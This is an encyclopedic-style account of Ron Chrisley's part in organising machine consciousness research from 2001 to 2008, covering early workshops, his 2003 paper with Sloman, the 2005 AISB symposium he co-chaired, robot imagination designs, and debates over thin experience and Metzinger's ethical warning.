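# Ron Chrisley's part in organising machine consciousness research

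## The first machine consciousness meetings and how Chrisley joined them, 2001 to 2004

Ron Chrisley is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Much of his work concerns machine consciousness, which some researchers call artificial consciousness. The field tries to model consciousness in artefacts or to create it in them. It took shape at a handful of meetings between 2001 and 2004, attended by neuroscientists, philosophers, roboticists and programmers. Chrisley is not on the programme of the first meeting. The clearest evidence that he had joined the field is a long theoretical paper from 2003, which he wrote with Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham.

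According to AMLD's *Ron Chrisley*, a profile from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, Chrisley worked as an AI programmer and research assistant while an undergraduate at Stanford, and did similar work at NASA Ames and Xerox PARC. He then researched speech recognition in Helsinki and at the ATR Laboratories in Japan. He became a lecturer in philosophy at Sussex in 1992 and received an Oxford doctorate in the subject in 1997. From 2001 to 2003, most of the field's formative years, he held a Leverhulme fellowship in artificial intelligence at Birmingham's School of Computer Science. By November 2003 his home page, *Ron Chrisley* (2003), listed him as Reader in Philosophy at Sussex and director of its Centre for Research in Cognitive Science (COGS).

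### What counts as machine consciousness

Most arguments in this area are about phenomenal states, which are states that there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or feeling pain. A robot can detect damage to its arm and pull the arm away, but whether the robot also feels pain is a separate question. Researchers can do a great deal of work without addressing it.

Owen Holland, a roboticist who was involved in several of the early meetings, adapted a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to separate weak from strong work on machine consciousness. According to the workshop description *AI and Consciousness*, weak work builds machines that simulate consciousness, or the cognitive processes that usually go with it, while strong work aims at machines that really have conscious states. Researchers can do weak work even if they think the strong project is hopeless.

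Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, cut the field more finely, into four kinds of work:

- **MC1** covers machines with the external behaviour that goes with consciousness in people. A program that tries to pass the Turing test by conversing like a human belongs here, even if it runs on an enormous lookup table.
- **MC2** covers machines with the cognitive characteristics of consciousness. A computer model of imagination would count, and it need not have any outward behaviour.
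- **MC3** covers machines with an architecture that somebody has claimed to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness. Gamez's example is the work of Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who simulate networks of neurons to test theories of attention and consciousness.
- **MC4** covers machines that are phenomenally conscious. Gamez's candidate, a tentative one, is a "neural animat" in which living neurons control a simulated animal.

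In Searle's terms, the first three are roughly weak and the fourth roughly strong. Gamez points out that a simulation of fear need not contain any fear, just as a computer model of the gold price contains no gold. The fit is only rough because a machine might have a mind, in the sense that it really understands things, without having any phenomenal states.

The scheme helps identify which project an objection applies to. Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any of them, counts against MC4 but not the other three. Hubert Dreyfus's list of things computers still cannot do applies mainly to MC1. Much of the early disagreement about machine consciousness arose because people raised objections to one of these projects against someone working on another.

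### Cold Spring Harbor and Skövde, 2001

The first meeting took place on 13–16 May 2001 at the Banbury Center of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. The programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists five organisers: the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the philosopher David Chalmers, the engineer Rodney Goodman, Holland, and Jerry Swartz, whose foundation sponsored the event. The meeting had nineteen talks. Bernard Baars spoke on his global workspace theory, according to which many specialised processes in the brain compete for access to a shared workspace, and whatever enters it becomes available to all the others. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at Memphis, presented a software agent based on that theory and said in his title that he did not know how conscious it was. Goodman and Holland asked whether an autonomous robot with intelligent control,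 operating in a changing environment, might also become conscious.

At the end, Koch asked for a show of hands on the question in the workshop's title. Holland recalled in his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) that all but one of the twenty or so participants voted yes. He took this as a sign that machine consciousness had gone from a philosophical diversion to a real possibility. The vote is weak evidence for that. Holland admitted that nobody had polled the room at the start, so the workshop may not have changed any minds, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are hardly a representative sample. A "yes" also leaves open what kind of machine could be conscious, and how soon. But the vote does show that a group including several leading consciousness researchers was willing to take a position on the question in front of colleagues.

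Neither Chrisley nor Sloman gave a talk. Sussex did have a speaker, whom the programme lists as J. Clark, on consciousness and perceptual knowledge.

A second meeting followed the same year in Skövde, Sweden. Its organisers and funders are hard to identify: Gamez lists the meeting without naming them, and so do the tutorial slides of Igor Aleksander, a neural network engineer at Imperial College London who was also a visiting fellow at Sussex. What the meeting added is clearer. Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, records that he introduced his "axioms" there. These are five statements that a person arrives at by introspection, and for each one Aleksander asks what mechanism could make it true of a machine:

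1. I am in the middle of a world "out there". The mechanism is a set of cells whose firing depends both on what is in view and on where the eyes or body are pointing, so that the internal picture stays locked to the world.
2. I can recall such worlds and imagine others. Here the cells form closed loops, which keep a pattern going when no input is driving it.
3. I am conscious only of what I attend to. The signals that steer the eyes outward can also steer the system's selection among its own internal patterns.
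4. I imagine future actions and choose among them. Learning links the internal patterns into chains, which the system can run through in advance.
5. My emotions affect my decisions and my decisions affect them. Some part of the system continually evaluates what it perceives and imagines.

Engineers can implement Aleksander's five axioms, and his group had built the first three and part of the fourth into a mobile robot. The five seemed to him necessary for consciousness, but he thought a sufficient set might be very large and might depend on who drew it up.

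### Sloman and Chrisley's argument

Holland turned the Cold Spring Harbor workshop into a double issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2003, which also came out as a book. According to Legg's *Book review* of the volume, some of the essays were solicited after the workshop. The workshop programme and the contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, show that five of the ten papers after Holland's introduction are by people who had not spoken at the workshop. Sloman and Chrisley's *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* is the longest of the ten, at forty pages.

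The paper begins with the objection that "consciousness" has no single well-defined meaning. People who feel sure they know what the word refers to, because they have it, give inconsistent answers. For example, most people will agree that someone asleep is unconscious. Many of the same people will agree that nobody can be frightened by a lion without being conscious, yet a sleeper can have a nightmare about one. If the concept is so easily shown to be inconsistent, it is premature to ask whether a given robot "has it". Sloman returned to the point in a later paper, where he cited the 2003 article for its warnings about claims to have implemented some key notion of consciousness.

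They then adopt the working hypothesis that the word, whatever exactly it means, refers to aspects of how humans and animals process information. They think these aspects are best studied at the level of the virtual machine. A chess program, for example, contains threats, captures and plans, and these have effects. A threat to the queen can cause the program to move a knight, but nobody who opened the computer would find a queen among the circuits. The threat is real, and the physical machine makes it possible, but the vocabulary of physics doesn't help to describe it.

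On this view, minds are virtual machines with many processes running at once. Their many states coexist and interact, and some may never show up in behaviour. In the simpler textbook kind of functionalism, a mind is in only one overall state at a time, and that state consists in its links to inputs, outputs and the next state.

Sloman and Chrisley expect design work to improve the concept of consciousness, much as a theory of matter let chemists classify substances better than they could by look and feel. One architecture only reacts to its surroundings. Another can also represent and compare actions it has not taken, and a third can also monitor and evaluate its own processes. Each supports states that the simpler ones cannot have. A researcher who knows a system's architecture can replace the question of whether it is conscious with the answerable question of which of these states it can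 be in.

The boldest step concerns qualia, the philosophers' name for the felt qualities of experience, such as the particular look of red. Suppose a robot's self-monitoring layer has no ready-made labels for the system's internal perceptual states and has to develop its own categories for them from its own history. These categories would let the robot notice that a round coin looks elliptical from where it is, or report that its vision has gone blurry. But what each category refers to depends on that one robot's internal states, so no other robot could be sure of having the same category. The robot would therefore have reason to talk about inner states that it knew directly and could not fully convey. It might well wonder whether another robot's red was like its own, and so arrive unprompted at the traditional puzzle about qualia. Sloman and Chrisley argue that if we can explain why such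 a robot finds it useful to speak of its qualia, we may have gone a long way towards explaining qualia.

The obvious objection is that they have explained talk about experience but not experience itself. Chalmers had already distinguished the "easy" problems of how a system discriminates, integrates information and reports its states from the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with feeling, and they seem to have addressed only the easy ones. It seems possible to conceive of a zombie, a being that has all the right processes and says all the right things about its qualia but feels nothing, and the robot might be one.

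They reply that when we judge such a zombie to be possible, we rely on our present concept of experience, the same muddled concept that needed repair. Building and dealing with systems that have different architectures may change that concept until the zombie no longer seems a coherent possibility, which would mean that the puzzle came from how we currently think.

This weakens the objection, since the appearance of a gap is poor evidence if the concepts that produce it are unreliable, but it does not close the gap. A follower of Chalmers can accept the whole account of why the robot talks as it does and still ask whether the robot experiences anything. Sloman and Chrisley can answer only by predicting how our concepts will change. Gamez was similarly cautious in his later survey. He thought building models might bring the hard problem closer to a solution, which is one reason not to let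 the problem stop the work.

Even someone who rejects the forecast can see that it implies philosophers and engineers should meet. If Sloman and Chrisley are right, philosophers cannot finish clarifying "consciousness" and then hand engineers a specification, because the clarifying depends on what the engineers find they can build. Engineers need the concepts while they build, since otherwise they cannot tell what they have built. Each group therefore needs the other's unfinished work, and a workshop is an easy way to get it.

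### Memphis, Birmingham, Turin and Antwerp, 2003 to 2004

The next meeting was the seventh annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), held in Memphis from 30 May to 2 June 2003. Those dates come from the conference programme, ASSC's *Models and Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2003). Aleksander's list also gives 2003, so Gamez's date of 2002 is a mistake. Franklin chaired the programme committee. The local organisers were three bodies at the University of Memphis, including its computer science department, and the programme lists no other funder.

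The part most relevant to machine consciousness was a plenary symposium on computational models. Sloman asked what kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness, Aleksander spoke on how a thing's mechanism bears on whether it is conscious, and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans discussed the search for the computational correlates of consciousness. The Cold Spring Harbor meeting had been private, but here the same questions had a main session at the general conference of consciousness science, alongside brain imaging and animal minds. The title of Sloman's talk is close to the theme of the joint paper, but Chrisley is not on the programme.

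The Birmingham workshop, later in the list for 2003, is the meeting where one would most expect to find Chrisley. Sloman worked in the city, and Chrisley held his fellowship there until that year. Aleksander describes it as an ESF workshop, which suggests that the European Science Foundation funded it. Neither Aleksander nor Gamez names the convenor or records who spoke or what Chrisley did there. He may well have helped run it, but his being based in Birmingham isn't enough to establish that. The workshop did bring a European research funder into a field that had begun with an American private foundation.

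The Turin workshop, from 29 September to 1 October 2003, was an event of Exystence, a European network of excellence for research on complex systems. Again the lists give no convenor. As the workshop's title, *Machine Consciousness: Complexity Aspects*, indicates, it brought to the subject the study of how large numbers of interacting parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Aleksander saw a direct connection between this and the looping neural activity behind his second axiom.

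Aleksander lists a machine consciousness meeting held in Antwerp in June 2004, in parallel with the eighth ASSC conference. ASSC's *ASSC8 Full Program* (2004) does not include this meeting, so it doesn't show who organised or paid for it. The programme's one satellite symposium was on coma. Machine consciousness was still well represented at the main conference. One poster session included Aleksander's axioms, Holland's robots, a "conscious robotic hand" from Antonio Chella and colleagues, and work by Murray Shanahan and Baars that applied the global workspace to the problem of how a machine picks out what is relevant.

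Chrisley spoke at this meeting, in a philosophy session on 26 June. His talk set out two problems for higher-order thought theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it. The subject is close to the self-monitoring layer of the 2003 paper, where a system's states also become objects of its own attention.

By then the field was attracting public money. Aleksander's slides list a grant of 500K to Holland at Essex from the EPSRC, the British funding council for engineering and physical sciences, to investigate robot consciousness, and a European Union call for architectures with awareness of the world and of themselves. In August 2004 a conference on brain-inspired systems in Stirling included a debate titled *Machine Consciousness: Does it Make Sense?*, with Holland and Aleksander among the speakers. Chrisley's name next appears on the preface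 to the AISB proceedings *Next Generation approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), which he wrote with Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance.

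## The 2005 AISB symposium and its research agenda

The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB) is based in the UK, and its conventions consist of separately organised symposia. Its 2005 convention, at the University of Hertfordshire in Hatfield, had ten, including one on machine consciousness on 12 and 13 April. AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) lists Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance as co-chairs. All three belonged to COGS at Sussex, and Torrance also worked at Middlesex University. The symposium is the earliest machine consciousness meeting that Chrisley is known to have helped organise. The three share the credit because the proceedings do not show how they divided the work.

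Thirteen other people sat on the programme committee, which refereed the submissions. Three worked in Britain, two each in Japan, Spain and Sweden, and one each in Austria, Canada, Denmark and Finland. Most were engineers, roboticists or brain scientists. Five of them, Aleksander, Pentti Haikonen, Takashi Ikegami, Shanahan and Tom Ziemke, also contributed papers, as did Torrance. These six wrote or co-wrote seven of the thirteen papers that follow the organisers' opening survey. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the programme a better guide to the work of the organisers and their colleagues than to the field at large. The other six papers added some variety, including one on Kant, one on psychotherapy and one on the legal status of conscious machines.

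### What the organisers proposed

In their joint survey, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance describe how machine consciousness had grown up separately from a set of new methods for studying natural consciousness, many of which emphasised the body, movement and dealings with other people. The organisers wanted consciousness science to guide the building of machines, and they wanted engineers' difficulties to show scientists where their theories were incomplete or wrong. They conceded that "next-generation" was a slightly odd name for this, since nobody agreed on what the first generation had been.

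The survey in the AISB volume picks out eight areas of consciousness research that could help:

- imagination, in the sense of rehearsing actions internally;
- emotion, and the feeling of emotion;
- development and self-creation, including how a system might acquire a sense of self by interacting with its surroundings;
- the enactive approach, on which experience consists in a living body's active dealings with its surroundings;
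- heterophenomenology, Daniel Dennett's method of treating reports of experience as data without assuming that they are true;
- synthetic phenomenology, which describes the experiences an artefact has or models;
- second-person approaches, which study experience through empathetic interaction, and neurophenomenology, which combines brain science with reports from people trained to describe their experience;
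- ethical and legal issues.

### Imagination

According to the organisers, the Birmingham and Turin meetings had shown that much of the recent work shared one idea: a robot learns to use its present sensation to predict what its sensors will register if it makes a given movement.

Suppose the robot is facing a wall, with a corridor to its left and a charger at the far end. It considers turning left, and *F* predicts the sight of an open corridor. The robot then feeds this prediction back into *F* as if it came from its sensors, and considers driving forward. *F* now predicts the sight of the charger. The robot has predicted the result of two moves without moving. It can repeat this for any number of moves, but errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one.

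The organisers cite a 1990 paper by Chrisley for the idea of giving a robot the ability to imagine by using a simple recurrent network, a neural network that feeds some of its own activity back in as input. Shanahan also lists him among the few researchers who had applied such ideas to robots. It was clear from the start that a robot could not imagine much using only raw sensor readings and motor commands, so Ziemke and two colleagues had their robot rehearse in broader categories, such as corners and corridors.

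Germund Hesslow, a Swedish committee member, had argued that thinking is simulated behaviour and perception. The brain can prepare a movement without making it, reactivate its sensory areas without a stimulus, and predict what the movement would have led to. On his account, a chain of such steps gives us our inner world. The organisers admit that it is hard to say exactly why imagination should be essential to consciousness. They suggest that a machine more plausibly has an inner life if some of its states have the same format as its perceptions but concern things it only anticipates. This can't be sufficient, because a chess program represents positions it has not reached in the same format as the one on the board, and hardly anyone thinks it has an inner life.

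Shanahan's design follows the brain most closely. In the AISB volume he describes a control system with two loops. The first reacts to what the robot sees by proposing a movement, but a veto holds the movement back until its "salience", a score for how strongly the system favours it, passes a threshold. The second loop rehearses the movement and adjusts the score. It applies Baars's global workspace theory. Simulated brain areas respond to each pattern the workspace broadcasts, and their responses compete to be broadcast next.

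He tested the system, which had almost 40,000 simulated neurons, on a simulated wheeled robot in a world containing a green, a red and a blue cylinder. In the run he reports, the robot saw the green cylinder and at first favoured turning right. The system rehearsed that turn, which called up an image of the red cylinder and activated "punish" neurons, and the score for turning right fell. It then rehearsed turning left, which called up the blue cylinder and activated "reward" neurons. The robot turned left about 17 seconds after first seeing the green cylinder, whereas a purely reactive robot would have turned right straight away.

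The run shows that rehearsal can change what a robot does, though only in a very simple world. Shanahan puts words like "conscious" and "emotional" in scare quotes when he applies them to the robot, and says it would be harder to resist using them literally if the system had 100,000 cortical regions instead of six.

Haikonen, who worked at Nokia's research centre, presented a design but no experiment. He proposed that a machine should imagine with the same circuits it uses to perceive. Each circuit signals a feature, such as red or round, and either a sensor or feedback from the rest of the system can activate it. If someone asks the machine what colour a tomato is, the word "tomato" activates the signals for small, round and red. The word "colour" then strengthens the colour circuit, so "red" stands out as the answer. Whole thoughts compete in a similar way, with several forming unconsciously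 and the strongest becoming the conscious thought, which the machine can report.

Haikonen recognised that if imagining a tomato and seeing one activate the same circuits, the machine needs some way to tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. He suggested attaching a true-or-make-believe value to memories.

Antonio Chella, Marcello Frixione and Salvatore Gaglio tried out Cicerobot, a real robot, as a guide at the archaeological museum in Agrigento, Sicily. Cicerobot represents each object as one or more simple three-dimensional shapes and their motion, and labels each shape as perceived or imagined. To plan a route, it draws up a rough plan in symbols, then imagines carrying it out in its three-dimensional model. In one case, it found while imagining the route that the edge of a table blocked its way to a door, so it looked for a way round before setting off.

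The three designs differ most in what they use for rehearsal. Shanahan's system follows learned associations between images, Haikonen's reactivates the features of perception, and Cicerobot moves shapes around in a geometric model. Cicerobot's method suits route planning best, because the robot can check directly whether two shapes would collide. But it depends on an accurate model of the scene.

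These designs also test the organisers' hope that failures in building would correct the science. Cicerobot needed to reconstruct moving scenes in three dimensions, which computer vision at the time could do only for a few slow-moving objects. That limitation gave no reason to doubt any theory of consciousness. One of Shanahan's difficulties is more informative. His system could explore one possibility and then another, but it had no equivalent of the logician's "either A or B", which people use all the time when they have incomplete information. So broadcasting and rehearsal, at least as he implemented them, leave out part of human thinking. The feedback the organisers wanted is possible, but someone first has to work out whether a failure comes from the theory or the engineering.

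### Emotion and Libet's finger

A robot that can imagine several futures still has to choose one. Shanahan's robot chooses using its reward and punishment neurons, and Haikonen wanted an emotional value system for the same purpose. Aleksander and his Imperial College colleagues Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee also used emotion to reinterpret a famous experiment on free will.

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to lift a finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot move round a circle marked with numbers. Participants noted where the dot was when they became aware of wanting to move. Electrical recordings showed that a "readiness potential" had begun in the brain about 350 milliseconds earlier. The psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded that conscious will is an illusion. In his view, an unconscious event causes both the feeling of willing and the movement, and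 we mistake the feeling for the cause.

Aleksander's group proposed a mechanism that would produce the same delay without the illusion. A conscious memory module runs through the options, recalling what each was like and the emotions that went with it. An unconscious emotion module adds up these emotions to give a "wantedness" score, *w*, and adds a random number, *r*. When *w + r* reaches a threshold, the emotion module sends a signal that freezes the memory module on the current option and releases the action. The person experiences the freezing as the moment of decision.

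Their example is a diner choosing from a restaurant menu. The diner chooses the dish under consideration if its wantedness plus *r* is at least 7, where *r* is the number of units switched on in a random network of ten, each as likely to be on as off. Pizza has a wantedness of 3, so it needs an *r* of at least 4, which happens 82.8% of the times it is considered. Salad gives less pleasure but no guilt and has a wantedness of 2, so it needs an *r* of at least 5, which happens 62.3% of the time. The diner might therefore sometimes pick the salad while liking pizza more.

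Libet's participants had already decided to lift a finger, and only the timing was open. With *w* at zero, the random process has to reach 7 by itself, which it does 17.2% of the time. If successive attempts are independent, the wait averages about six attempts and varies from one trial to the next. Aleksander's group identify the triggering signal with the readiness potential. It comes before the felt moment of decision, as Libet found, but the conscious intention to lift a finger came earlier still and started the process.

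The model shows that Wegner's conclusion does not follow from Libet's data, since a system could produce the same data even if its conscious intentions helped cause its actions. It does not show that people are such systems, and Aleksander's group say plainly that they don't expect to find this exact machinery in the brain. It is also somewhat awkward to call the readiness potential emotional when, on the group's own account, emotions contribute nothing in Libet's task and the outcome depends entirely on chance. Wegner could also ask what caused the original intention. The organisers draw the more modest lesson, which seems right, that deciding when to lift a finger is an unusual case of willing and a poor basis for conclusions about other cases.

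### The enactive approach

In all these designs, the events that are supposed to matter for consciousness happen inside the machine. Supporters of the enactive approach think this is the wrong place to look. On one version of the approach, seeing a plate as round means having a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if you tilted it or walked around it. Perceptual experience, on this view, is the exercise of this kind of skill and has relatively little to do with structures inside the brain.

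The organisers note that this contrasts strongly with the approach of Shanahan, who works hard to reproduce the brain's structures. The clearest opposition to inner simulation at the symposium came from Ikegami, of the University of Tokyo, who simulated a round agent with thirty neurons moving over a patterned surface. The agent switched between styles of movement even on an unchanging pattern, and its internal activity changed along with them. Ikegami concluded that the agent was responding to how its input unfolded over time, which depended on how it moved, rather than to the input at any one moment.

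Ikegami applied the same thinking to rats, which behave at some choice points in a maze as if they were trying out the options. He thought they were guided by the maze itself, through the way their view changed as they moved, rather than by a mental map. The organisers doubted that his model had isolated anything distinctive of conscious states. Ikegami pointed out that his agent's wandering between patterns of activity also occurs in systems that aren't alive.

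Haikonen thought the two approaches could be combined. If perceiving is exploring how sensations depend on movement, then imagining could be exploring how expected sensations would depend on movements one only considers making. This makes inner simulation a secondary use of the skill enactivists say we use in perceiving. It works well as an account of imagination, but it doesn't settle whether the skill or the simulation matters for consciousness. A robot might deal skilfully with its surroundings but be unable to rehearse anything. An enactivist of this kind might count it as a candidate for perceptual experience, provided its skill also informed its reasoning, but someone who thinks consciousness consists in an inner world would not.

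Susan Stuart, a philosopher at Glasgow, cited the case of Ian Waterman as some evidence that the body matters. Waterman lost the sense that tells people where their limbs are, and with it his coherent sense of self. He regained his sense of self only after he had learned to move again by watching his body closely. The case supports the view that feedback from movement helps to maintain a coherent self. But Waterman remained conscious without that feedback, so the case gives less support to the view that experience consists in bodily activity.

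### The engineering criterion and "thin" experience

Because researchers disagreed so much about what consciousness is, the field needed a way to tell whether it was succeeding. It also faced opposition from dualists, who think that no physical account of consciousness can be complete, and from some physicalists, who define consciousness so biologically that no artefact could have it. The organisers answered both groups with an approach that people had called "engineering" since the Birmingham meeting. Its supporters count a machine as a success if it does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them, without claiming to know whether the machine is conscious.

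The organisers add a list of thirteen features that such a machine might have, including autonomy, emotion, attention, imagination and a belief that it is conscious. One item, "vivid/meaningful sensation/perception", seems out of place. If vivid sensation means felt sensation, engineers would have to settle the question the criterion was supposed to let them avoid.

The criterion also depends on who is judging. In another version, the organisers say it is enough for a system to behave in a way that would lead us to assume an organism was aware. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, who wrote about machines in therapy, were willing to apply the term "machine consciousness" to any system whose users believe it has the relevant characteristics. By that standard, even a program like ELIZA, which imitated a therapist by rephrasing what people typed, qualifies to some degree. The organisers clearly wanted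 something more demanding, but they don't explain how much more a machine would have to do or whom it would have to convince.

Torrance, one of the co-chairs, made a deeper criticism in *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness*. He argued that most work in the field relied on a "thin" idea of experience, which he compared to thinking of the shine on a patent leather shoe as an extra layer on top of the leather. If experience is like that, we can always imagine removing it and leaving everything else in place, as critics of machine consciousness do when they appeal to zombies.

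Defenders of the field usually respond to critics in one of three ways. Some reject felt experience as a confused notion, some redescribe it as a kind of information processing, and others leave the question open and aim only at the functions of consciousness. Torrance thought all three groups had accepted their critics' picture of experience as something detachable. He cited the 2003 paper by Sloman and his own co-chair, Chrisley, as an example of both the first and second responses.

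Torrance instead proposed a "thick" conception, drawn from the enactive approach. On this view, experience is part of being a living body with its own purposes, and we can't coherently separate it from the rest. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, so things can go well or badly for it. He did not claim to have refuted the argument that a being could have all this and feel nothing, but he expected that argument to lose its appeal as people worked out the thick conception.

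Torrance's charge does apply to the engineering criterion. The organisers say that most researchers would consider their main goal achieved by a machine with all thirteen features, even if doubts remained about whether it was "really" conscious. This treats real consciousness as something left over once the functions are in place, which is the thin conception. One can defend the criterion as a rule for deciding when a project has succeeded, with no implications for what experience is. That defence works for researchers who only want to model consciousness, but not for those who want to create it, whom Torrance mainly had in mind.

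The thick conception also has a difficulty, because Torrance says that even the most primitive organisms maintain themselves in the relevant way, so self-maintenance can't be enough for experience unless bacteria have it too. Someone puzzled about why brain processes should feel like anything can be just as puzzled about why living should. Torrance seems more convincing about what the field would have to do if he were right. Shanahan's robot has reward neurons, but its continued existence doesn't depend on which cylinder it turns towards. A machine that met Torrance's standard would have to be much more like an organism. He did not think this was impossible, but he warned that success might be a lot further off than his colleagues believed.

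### Metzinger's warning

Torrance also complained that people had discussed machine consciousness "more or less in a moral vacuum". He quoted a 2003 warning by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, which Holland had pointed out to him. Metzinger argued that a system can consciously suffer only if it has a model of itself that is available throughout the system. Such a model makes the system experience its failures, inner conflicts and disintegration as happening to itself. Metzinger concluded that all attempts to create artificial self-models of this kind, or even to risk creating them, should be banned from serious academic research.

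In their joint survey, the organisers call Metzinger's position "a rather overzealous prohibition". They point out that our children will probably suffer to some degree, and that we don't think this makes it wrong to have them. But they add that artificial consciousnesses would not be like human children, and might differ from us in profound and unpredictable ways. They accept that Metzinger has set a strong challenge to anyone trying to create consciousness, and that such researchers need to pay more attention to the ethics of their work.

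The comparison with children defeats the principle that we must never create anything that might suffer, but Metzinger's case for a ban can survive without that principle. Parents know roughly what hurts a child and what helps, because they were once children and can draw on the experience of many other parents. The first people to build a conscious machine would have no comparable knowledge, so they might not recognise its suffering or know how to stop it. The organisers' own caveat therefore removes most of the reassurance the comparison offered.

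The engineering criterion makes this worse, because an engineer can build a robot without deciding whether it is really conscious but needs some view on the matter to decide what the robot is owed. Gamez had presented a partial answer at the symposium, a scale for ranking machines by how likely they are to be conscious, which he intended partly for such ethical decisions.

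## Journal issue, tutorial, European networks and later symposia, 2006 to 2026

The year after the Hatfield symposium, Chrisley, Aleksander and Shanahan gave consciousness scientists a three-hour tutorial called "Machine models of consciousness". It took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on the afternoon of 23 June 2006, just before the tenth ASSC conference opened. In their abstract, included in ASSC's *10th Gathering* (2006), they ordered the work of several laboratories from "functional" to "material".

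At the functional end, people attribute consciousness to a machine because of its behaviour. The tutorial put Franklin's software there, along with general frameworks by Haikonen and by Sloman and Chrisley. The material end includes models that stay close to brain anatomy, such as those of Baars and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, and models of basic biochemical processes. According to the abstract, only work at the material end tries to model phenomenology, meaning what experience is like for the system. Aleksander (2007), in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, likewise associates fine-grained neural systems with internal states that resemble sensations.

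This scheme conflates how closely a model follows the brain with whether it is supposed to capture experience. In their 2003 paper, Sloman and Chrisley tried to explain qualia using a self-monitoring program with no brain anatomy, yet the tutorial put their framework at the end where nobody attempts phenomenology. A critic who thought they had explained only talk about experience would have put it in the same place. The programme does not show which of the three speakers taught what, so it is hard to say whether Chrisley chose that position for his own work.

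### The 2007 special issue

Clowes, Torrance and Chrisley next edited an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Holland's double issue four years earlier. The University of Sussex's repository lists their editorial as *Machine Consciousness: Embodiment and Imagination*. Embodiment and imagination were two of the four themes in the subtitle of the 2005 symposium, along with development and intersubjectivity.

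Aleksander, Haikonen, Stuart, Torrance and Ziemke, who had all given papers at the 2005 symposium, wrote for the journal, as did Hesslow and Holland, who had sat on the symposium's programme committee. Selmer Bringsjord, a critic of the idea that minds are computational, was among the newcomers. Clowes wrote on how inner speech helps to organise conscious experience, and Chrisley and Joel Parthemore wrote on synthetic phenomenology.

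In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) make a bolder claim for imagination than anyone had made at Hatfield. They discuss an existing robot that can simulate perception, and argue that there is a prima facie case that it has an inner world in the same sense as a human being. They admit that the robot is extremely simple, but think engineers could improve it, without adding new principles, until it seemed intuitively reasonable to say that it had an inner world.

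The last step is less helpful than it looks, because if the improved robot works on the same principles as the simple one, then either the simple one already had a rudimentary inner world or our intuitions are responding to size and complexity. Shanahan had said much the same in 2005 about a scaled-up version of his own system. Both may well be right about how people would react, but that is evidence about people, and someone can accept it while doubting that simulated perception amounts to an inner world.

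Holland's contribution, *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), treated embodiment the most literally. He started from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's suggestion in the 1940s that an organism could behave intelligently by carrying in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. Holland proposed splitting this into two interacting models, one of the world and one of the agent. The agent could then predict an action's result by having its model of itself perform the action in its model of the world. His group at Essex had built a robot, CRONOS, that was functionally similar to a human body and had both models, though the whole system was not yet complete.

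Holland thought the robot's model of itself might be "transparent" in Metzinger's sense, meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model and so takes the model to be itself. He suggested that this could provide a useful analogue of a conscious entity. Yet Holland had pointed Torrance to Metzinger's call for a ban. An analogue need not be conscious, but if Metzinger's theory is right, his warning applies more strongly as the analogue gets closer to a conscious entity.

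Haikonen took a broader view in *Essential issues of conscious machines* (2007). He thought developers should build complete systems that combine perception, imagination, motivation and inner speech, and should not expect to solve these one at a time.

### The collective review of *Artificial Consciousness*

While the three editors were preparing their issue, Chella and Riccardo Manzotti published *Artificial Consciousness*, a book of fifteen papers. The three editors invited the issue's contributors to review the book. Eight volunteered, including the editors, and Uziel Awret joined them. The reviews were meant for the special issue, but it had filled up, so the journal printed them a year later as *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008).

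According to the article, a comment may not reflect the views of all nine authors. Each chapter of the book had one reviewer, and the editors then joined the reviews together with very little editing. The article does not identify who wrote which part, so Chrisley's role as corresponding author does not show which criticisms were his. Two of the nine, Aleksander and Ziemke, also had chapters in the book.

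Even so, the reviewers were critical. Chella's chapter was about Cicerobot, the museum guide he had presented at Hatfield. He argued that a new generation of robots must have some form of artificial consciousness, because they will need to attend to what is relevant, choose their own goals and decide how to reach them. His reviewer answered that Lego robots in first-year university courses already do this when they find their way around Wumpus World, a standard AI teaching puzzle. Chella also said that Cicerobot had a "conscious perception loop", but the reviewer found only an ordinary flow of data in the diagram and saw no reason to call the loop conscious. The reviewer thought the engineering was competent, but that describing it in loaded philosophical terms did nothing to make the robot conscious.

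Cicerobot differs from a simple Lego robot in that it rehearses its route, and this perhaps gives it imagination in the sense that interested the 2005 organisers. But the rehearsal does not explain what "conscious" adds to "perception loop".

The engineering criterion from the 2005 survey has the same problem. If student robots can already attend, choose and plan in some sense, a list of such features is too easy to satisfy unless each one is strictly defined.

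Chella does not seem to have replied in print, but he drew a relevant distinction at a later symposium in York, according to an attendee's report, *Impressions and Links from AISB 2011* (Laub, 2011). Robot vision usually reduces a camera's signal to a much smaller set of values. Chella regarded such reductions as "unconscious" processing, and held that a conscious process must use the full richness of the signal. This at least gives "conscious perception" a distinct meaning, but the reviewer could repeat the objection, because the process would still be a loop, only with more data.

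Ricardo Sanz and two colleagues received the same complaint. They had argued that software controllers were becoming too complex for traditional design methods, and that "conscious" controllers would have to take over. Their reviewer pointed out that the conscious system in their diagram almost exactly matched an agent that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had described in 1991 without suggesting it was conscious.

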